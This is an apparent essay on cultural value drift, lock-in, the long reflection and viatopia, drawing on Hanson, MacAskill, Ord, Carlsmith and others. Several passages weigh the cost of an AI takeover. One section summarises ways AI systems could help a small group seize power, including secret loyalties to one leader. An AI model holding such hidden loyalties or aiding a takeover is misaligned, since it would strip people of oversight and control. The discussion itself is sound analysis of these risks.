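In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means this literally. In the general theory of selection, a descendant is anything similar to you that you cause to exist and that can cause more things like itself. Even a pebble has descendants if it knocks other pebbles along, though they aren't worth much because the chain soon stops. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most from us, most need our help, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

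Several readers answered that people care about particular people, or about traits such as the capacity for human-like experience, rather than about descendants as such. This seems right. Natural selection may explain why we love our children, but it doesn't follow that we should love whatever counts as a child in evolutionary terms. An AI that killed humanity would also do badly by Hanson's own standard, because it would destroy all our other descendants.

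### Too little selection

Hanson's more recent work is about a different danger. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that modern cultures are changing quickly with too little selection to correct their mistakes. He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed.

According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. They changed slowly, and famine, war and disease often destroyed those that adopted harmful customs. Since then, most of them have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of wealth and peace. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists, whom we treat as heroes, change our norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society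 survive.

Technology and business methods still improve, because one company can try something new and others can copy it if it works. Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as when to marry or how many children to have. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, explains this worry by analogy with biology. Hanson thinks that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. If there is only one culture, selection between cultures can't happen.

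Hanson calls this problem cultural drift. Vallinder uses the same term more narrowly, for random changes in how common a custom is, which matter most in small populations. Hanson's clearest example is falling fertility, which he thinks could shrink the world's population and economy and stop innovation. Small religious groups with large families might then inherit the world in a few centuries, become rich and peaceful, and start to drift too. He also suspects that drift has contributed to mental illness, drug addiction and excessive spending on education and medicine.

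The evidence for a single world culture is mixed. In support, MacAskill notes that no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the COVID-19 vaccines developed in early 2020. But the World Values Survey shows that countries' values have moved further apart since 1981. Elites may be more alike than the populations they govern. Selection can also work without cultures dying out, since people still migrate to successful societies and imitate them. Hanson replies that imitation no longer corrects mistakes reliably, because what gives people high status has begun to drift too.

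Low fertility is harder to dismiss, but a culture that reproduces well is not necessarily a good one. Hanson answers that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to want a culture adaptive enough to last, but not one as adaptive as possible, since a perfectly adapted culture could consist of the tireless workers in Bostrom's second scenario.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson proposes that people solve the problem by steering culture deliberately, since restoring poverty, war and disease would be terrible and splitting the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation. People would have to come to value adaptation, design more competent governments, and learn how to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies. For example, betting markets might estimate a group's chances of long-term success, and its leaders would earn rewards when the estimate rose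 and lose their jobs when it fell. Hanson also thinks letting capitalism run almost everything might solve the problem, and that this may soon happen if AIs replace humans in the economy.

This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's objection to MacAskill. Both want to steer cultural evolution, though Hanson would steer it towards survival rather than particular moral views. His plan might be less dangerous if many small groups each had their own leaders and markets, but a world government that used it could entrench its own idea of success. Hanson still thinks something has to replace the old forms of selection. He warned on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in October 2026 that civilisations might otherwise keep rising and falling indefinitely.

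### What a takeover would cost

Hanson's arguments suggest that people who worry about existential risk exaggerate how bad it would be to lose control to AI. They compare a future run by AIs with unfamiliar values to one in which humanity's present values survive. If those values would be lost anyway, the right comparison is between AIs and human descendants whose values would also be unfamiliar to us.

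Suppose that, by your present values, a future guided by those values would be worth 100 and one run by AIs would be worth 5. If humans kept your values, preventing an AI takeover would be worth 95. But if drift reduced the value of a human future to 15, preventing a takeover would be worth only 10. Reducing the chance of takeover by ten percentage points would then add 1 to the future's expected value rather than 9.5.

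The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how much better the future would be under our descendants than under AIs. The human future may be worth more than 15, because our descendants could have unfamiliar values and still create a wonderful future. But that possibility also makes it harder to assume that the AIs' future would be nearly worthless. If the human future were worth 80 and the AI one 70, preventing a takeover would again be worth 10.

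Even if the objection is right, a takeover in which AIs killed eight billion people would be a catastrophe, whatever happened in the next million years. The objection also applies differently to an extinction that leaves no successors. If drift lowers the value of a human future from 100 to 15, preventing such an extinction is worth 15. But survival remains very valuable if a drifted future would still be worth 80. So drift, like persistence scepticism, gives a follower of maxipok reason to distinguish between the end of civilisation and a change in who runs it.

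### Whether human drift would be smaller

The simplest reply is that humans would be less strange than AIs. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a debate in which Katja Grace suggested that values such as experiencing happiness have changed little, while people's ideas about how to achieve them have changed a lot. AIs could want anything, but the range of possible human values may be limited because we are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how much human values can vary.

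Hanson's own account of cultural drift gives Grace some support. He suggests that as selection weakens, people may be returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, work and religion. If so, human nature pulls values in a particular direction, which would limit how far biological humans could drift. This pull might not apply to AIs, or to people who uploaded and redesigned their minds.

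Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, also doubts that AIs would be as similar to us as Hanson expects. Developers may train an AI to do a human job without giving it human values. Laws may restrain AIs while humans can enforce those laws, but not necessarily once AIs have most of the military power. One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by pointing out that intelligent people don't band together to rob everyone else. AIs might likewise have too little in common to unite against humans, and one that tried to organise a takeover would risk being betrayed. This makes takeover seem less likely, but it gives little indication of how good the future would be if AIs did take over.

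Carlsmith's other reply is that some changes in values are improvements by the standards of the people who held the old ones. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have come to reject it if someone had explained why he was wrong. If so, stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Such changes are not value drift, because the people who held the old values would endorse them on reflection.

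Hanson can't easily accept this reply, because he thinks that reasoning has had little to do with how values change. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that this is the wrong test, because almost anyone, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that earlier people didn't replace them with someone who had different values. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they left our values alone. If they would be horrified, as Hanson's view seems to imply, their example is a warning.

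Carlsmith concludes that if drift would make the future worthless, we have reason to exert more control over it rather than stop caring. In the example, if better education and institutions raised the value of a human future from 15 to 50, the value of preventing an AI takeover would also rise, from 10 to 45. So work against drift and work against takeover can each make the other more valuable.

Controlling future values need not mean freezing today's opinions or brainwashing anyone. For example, if a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it towards a button that will create someone with better values, you haven't changed anybody's mind. But Carlsmith still feels uneasy about choosing the values of future people, and thinks we should take this unease seriously.

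### Coordinating against selection

If selection is the main threat, future people could agree to resist it, since they would understand it far better than foragers or farmers did. MacAskill and Assadi rely on this possibility, and Bostrom's singleton is one way to bring it about.

A small number of people who refused to cooperate could undermine the agreement. Suppose a group with 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth spends nothing on art, leisure or charity, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. The group will own half of the world's wealth after about 700 years. But a government could cancel the group's advantage with an annual tax of about 1 per cent on its wealth. Resisting selection need not require total control over what people think or do, as long as nobody can escape the tax.

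A colony around a distant star could ignore the Earth's laws for centuries before anyone arrived to enforce them. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* reports Hanson's worry that a civilisation determined to prevent value drift might therefore not settle other stars for a billion years. The commenter adds that solving AI alignment would not remove the problem, because if AIs were only as well aligned as humans are, their values could still drift, and would probably do so faster.

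Staying at home would give up the enormous future that makes survival so valuable in Bostrom's argument. Sending out colonies with AGI-run institutions to enforce the agreement would sacrifice less. That would protect the colonists' values from competition, but the founders would have to decide in advance which changes to allow.

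## Whether anything should be locked in

Founders who wanted to leave every future change open would face a problem, because one possible change is to forbid all the others. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his claim that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

### What an open society would have to fix

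Suppose an open society holds an election every four years, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that the winners abolish elections and make themselves impossible to remove. Because that change would be permanent, the society has only an even chance of staying open for about 275 years. If abolishing elections required a large supermajority, and this cut the chance to 0.01 per cent, the figure would be almost 28,000 years. But a supermajority rule also makes it harder to correct mistakes made by the people who wrote it.

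Ord suggests that humanity might adopt the principle of minimising lock-in. Since some options would destroy many others, this might mean locking in only the minimisation of lock-in itself. But in passages from *The Precipice* quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, by MichaelA (2020), Ord prefers a softer approach. For example, people could require a long delay or a large supermajority before allowing deliberate human extinction, rather than forbidding it for ever. That would prevent a rash decision but leave room for the unlikely discovery that extinction would be best.

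In its video based on MacAskill's book, A Happier World accepts the paradox if we lock in something like reason, reflection and empathy. One way to test this is to imagine people doing the same in the eighteenth century. Many educated Europeans valued reason and empathy, but thought that slaves, women or atheists deserved less empathy. Making their understanding of these values permanent would have been a disaster, though locking in only the words would have settled little. MacAskill doesn't want to make today's Western values permanent either. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

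Locking in only procedures is safer, but procedures contain values too. The US Constitution sets out how it can be amended, but puts a few matters beyond amendment. No amendment made before 1808 could let Congress ban the import of slaves, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Congress's ban on the trade took effect as soon as the first protection expired. The second has no end date, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people.

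Tolerance is a harder case because intolerant groups might use it to take power, as Persson and Savulescu fear. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the paradox of tolerance. He thought a tolerant society should keep arguing with intolerant movements while argument could hold them in check, but should claim the right to suppress those that answered with violence.

A permanent order would need somebody to decide which groups were intolerant. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* reports that writers have cited Popper's paradox to call for outlawing a German party with nearly 20 per cent support, banning far-right protests in France and punishing people who deny the Holocaust. People would have good reason to try to capture the power to make such decisions. This danger is smaller if the permanent rule bans only acts, such as using violence or refusing to hold an election,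 and not opinions.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both promoted a more ambitious way of keeping options open, which they call the long reflection. *What is existential security* describes Ord's strategy for humanity, in which people first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and people take as long as they need to work out which kind of future would be best. They try to achieve that future only afterwards.

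Suggestions for how long this might take range from centuries to a million years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, and compared this to a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is more like seven hours in an 80-year life, which still seems modest. By Bostrom's reasoning, the delay would reduce the future's value by only about 0.001 per cent.

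The risk of disaster while people waited could cause a much larger expected loss than the delay itself. At Ord's estimate for natural disasters of one in 10,000 per century, humanity would have about a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe in 10,000 years. If settling other star systems would have removed that risk, the expected loss from the risk would be a thousand times the loss from the delay. So safety has to come first and be very thorough.

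Ordinary life would continue during the long reflection. Ord compares it to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects lasted for centuries while people got on with other things. It would forbid only acts that could plausibly lock in much of the future, such as settling other galaxies, until people were confident about their broad aims, even if some questions remained unanswered. MacAskill wants AI systems to help by offering arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it.

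The long reflection may not lead people to agree, but it does not depend entirely on agreement. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and says he would be more doubtful that there was one if they didn't. But he also accepts that they might settle on a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. The long reflection does require that humanity stay safe and that nobody take an irreversible step while it lasts.

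### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, doubted that people could forbid a few momentous acts and leave everything else alone. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he thinks that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around cars, but undoing that change would now be very hard. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much closer coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

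He also worries that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision and so lock in the regime that was set up to prevent lock-in.

One reply is that the long reflection could permit changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle. Hanson answered that perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible if the difficulty of reversing it doesn't matter. This shows that reversibility is a matter of degree, but laws often draw lines on matters of degree. A rule against launching probes to other galaxies would leave people free to rebuild their cities, and might need inspectors only at launch sites.

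Other technologies are harder to separate. One commenter gave the example of a treatment that stopped ageing, which might change society permanently. But governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding everyone to live past 120 for the next few thousand years. The difficulty is greatest when nearly everybody wants the irreversible change for themselves.

Some of Hanson's critics noted that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change, and that many people still dislike change. This makes a static society more feasible, but also makes it more reasonable to fear, as Hanson does, that such a society would never end. Others argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a society shaped by ruthless competition. Hanson disagrees about competition and would prefer an unregulated world of uploaded minds to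 an eternal long reflection.

Reversing the default would partly solve the veto problem. If the restrictions expired every 50 years unless a large majority renewed them, no small group could prolong them, but a small group could end them by refusing to renew. The default therefore determines whether the long reflection is more likely to last too long or to end too soon.

### The order of events

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people could not reach safety without first making the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. They might also make themselves more intelligent, or live much longer so that those who began the reflection could see it finished. If any of these steps was a mistake, it might be too late to correct it.

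Stocker also doubts that the long reflection would be stable. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain a great deal, each group has a reason to go before the others. Knowing this, each expects the reflection to fail and has even less reason to wait. Preventing this might take an authoritarian government, and whether to have one is another question people were supposed to consider before acting. Even if it worked, about 500 generations would have to give up possible gains for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

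MichaelA answers a similar worry by arguing that people who had reached existential security would already have found ways to stop small groups from taking catastrophic actions. That is a fair point about weapons, but a group that wants to settle a distant galaxy isn't threatening to kill anybody, and its neighbours may want to go too.

Faster reflection would avoid some of these problems. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought to date took about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. It could repeat all that thought in about a millionth of a second. But someone would have to build the computer and decide how it should reason, and people could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime. Speed also may not help if the reasoning is poor. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human failings that may be hard to fix even with AI assistance, such as adopting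 partial solutions too optimistically.

Stocker's objection is strong against a plan that requires nearly perfect safety before any important choice, but weaker against a plan to favor reversible routes to safety. For example, countries could reduce their nuclear arsenals under a treaty they were free to leave, without creating a world government.

Some people argue that we should concentrate on survival now because our descendants can reflect later and decide the rest. In a passage that MichaelA includes, Lukas Gloor argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will probably avoid the worst futures anyway. He thinks the greater danger is that such people never get control, and that preventing extinction does little about this.

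### Authority and consent

MacAskill writes that if lock-in is going to happen, "we" should push towards open-minded and morally exploratory values, but that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and the movement around him are presuming to act as humanity's legislators without consent from the living, let alone from future people.

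Most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting values came from conquest, so Schliesser describes value lock-in as generally the project of "team evil", meaning imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists. He thinks people shouldn't try to lock in values, even better ones.

Schliesser also distinguishes the "plurality of values" that MacAskill wants to preserve from real tolerance of moral disagreement, which has to include people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas to argue that being made to take part in something one finds repugnant is very bad. If people are told they must explore new moral views or accept human enhancement, many will be indignant and some will resist.

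Fin Moorhouse describes a disagreement about what a great future requires in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, and might see no value in one run by AI successors, however much those successors had reflected. Others think a great future would have to be radically different from the present. The first group would think that a society that leaves its values open to change is already giving up what matters most.

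MacAskill could reply that campaigners don't need permission. Nobody authorised the early abolitionists, and future people can't consent to anything we do, including doing nothing. This is a good defence of arguing for a view, since other people remain free to reject it, but a poor defence of building an institution that later generations could not abolish. So Schliesser's objection becomes stronger the harder a measure is to reverse, whether the values behind it are good or bad.

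Governments could give some sort of consent by signing treaties. But as someone on the EA Forum pointed out, rivals such as the United States, China and Russia would find it much harder to agree on which values to fix, or even on how to choose them, than to agree not to end the world. People with ambitious plans for the future might then be tempted to impose a decision on everyone else, as with the strong world government that improves safety but reduces freedom. An agreement to postpone the decision is more like an agreement to avoid catastrophe, because rivals can sign it without settling their disagreements.

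### Commitments that expire

Several of MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) are meant to postpone decisions. He says nobody has examined them in depth, and he expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

One is to write reauthorisation clauses into major new laws and institutions, so that they end after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. If AI made everything happen much faster, the limit could instead be an amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so every law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer was "an act of force and not of right". This is close to Schliesser's point about consent.

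MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. Five years later they started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect after another four years. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Expiry dates are less suitable for rules we are confident we will always need. If a ban on weapons that could end civilisation had to be renewed every 20 years, with a 1 per cent chance of failure each time, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of lapsing within 1,000 years. MacAskill recommends temporary terms mainly for decisions we don't yet know how to make well, such as those about the rights of AI systems.

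The proposal assumes that early arrangements would otherwise persist, and that later people would choose better. Those people don't have to converge on the moral truth, but they must have learned something and still be free to act on it. An expiry date would do little to constrain an institution that had used its 20 years to acquire an army of loyal AI systems.

### Delaying claims to space

MacAskill also wants to delay claims to resources in space. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. He thinks the likely rule at present is "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes resources first keeps them.

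A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, with an exception for scientific missions. MacAskill suggests that governments might accept such a clause because they would give up nothing today. Restrictions could also start only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's, but that might leave little time. If the space economy then doubled every year and the Earth's did not grow, the space economy would be larger in less than seven years.

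A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that any treaty would restrain a country with a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but thought other policies were worth investigating. Delay may also have a downside even if it works, because moral trade over distant galaxies may be easier before people become rich.

The case for delay depends heavily on persistence, because the first division of space matters for the long term only if owners can keep what they take. It depends less on convergence, because people who never agreed about what is good might still use the extra time to negotiate a fairer division, as long as none of them became strong enough to ignore the others.

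### Dividing power over AGI

Whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, even without planning to. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power: AI systems could be loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties, or only that group might have access to the most dangerous capabilities. MacAskill suggests that companies train AI to obey the law and refuse to assist coups, that they limit even senior executives' access, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

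Countries could also divide power by developing AGI through a multilateral project, or America's allies could strengthen their position in the supply chain for computer chips, which already depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. MacAskill thinks sharing would be in the leading country's interest. If AGI made the world economy 1,000 times as large, a guaranteed 80 per cent share and an 80 per cent chance of taking everything would have the same expected value, 800 times today's economy, but the gamble would carry a 20 per cent chance of leaving the country with nothing.

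This conflicts with another of MacAskill's aims, slowing AI development when it becomes dangerously fast. A country or coalition with a large lead can slow down without losing its lead, but a large lead is also a concentration of power. His preferred versions therefore divide power within the leading country, among several democracies or across the whole world, all of which are harder to arrange than winning the race.

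Dividing power makes the most sense if values will not converge, because a minority with the right view would then need resources to trade. The division also has to last after rulers no longer need human workers or soldiers, when MacAskill thinks even democracies might become autocratic.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill looks for an aim that could connect these proposals. A viatopia is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible example. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to lost travellers who climb a hill to see where they are, even though they don't yet know where to go.

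The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, and let better arguments win over time. It would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

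That last condition raises the lock-in paradox again, because someone has to decide what counts as a better argument and how hard it should be to change the rules of debate. MacAskill thinks a good enough method of moral reasoning is easier to reach than a good enough set of values, because a slightly wrong method may correct itself, whereas people with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. But if reflection has as many free parameters as he and Moorhouse argue, the choice of method could determine the conclusion.

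A commenter on *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim* suggested that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopoly and taxed harmful side effects. Another replied that perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That is compatible with one person owning nearly everything while billions live in misery, so a good outcome would depend heavily on redistribution. The first commenter agreed. Markets also respond only to those who can pay, which excludes animals and people who don't yet exist.

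Viatopia doesn't require everyone to converge, but being "on track for a near-best future" requires that enough people with power discover what is best, or make good bargains with those who do. MacAskill thinks a near-best future is unlikely. A society with all the primary goods on his list could still be on track for a mediocre future, and its members might have no way to tell.

### Improving society step by step

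Popper thought people should deal with the most urgent evils one at a time instead of designing an ideal society. He called this piecemeal engineering, and argued that attempts to rebuild a whole society were likely to end in dictatorship. Small reforms also let people learn from mistakes. A Happier World gives the example of Shenzhen, where China tried more liberal economic policies from 1979. Average income there grew about 200-fold in 40 years, and the experiment inspired reforms elsewhere in the country.

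Forethought objects that this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first. The commenter who favoured markets asked when the two approaches would recommend different things, since a reformer also wants wealth, knowledge and peace. They would differ if a company offered cheap energy now in exchange for permanent ownership of part of the solar system. A reformer who looked only at urgent problems might accept, while someone aiming at viatopia would probably ask for a lease.

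One reader of *Better Futures* asked why we should aim at a near-best future if we will probably miss it, and preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea, which we should steer towards better waters. Suppose steady reform would reliably produce a future worth 8 out of 100, while aiming for the best would produce 100 if it succeeded and 2 if it failed. Aiming for the best has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is more than about 6 per cent.

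Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a rule of thumb, not a reason to gamble everything on such a future. He hopes both approaches will usually recommend similar actions, such as preventing concentrations of power. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus warned that they may not, because the nearest improvement can lead away from the ideal.

People can reform society step by step without agreeing on the best future, and no single reform has to last, because people can make others later. But they must remain able to change things and still recognise the problems as problems. Society could get stuck at whichever step it has reached if lock-in comes soon. If values drift far enough, people may keep reforming society forever and turn it into something today's reformers would hate.
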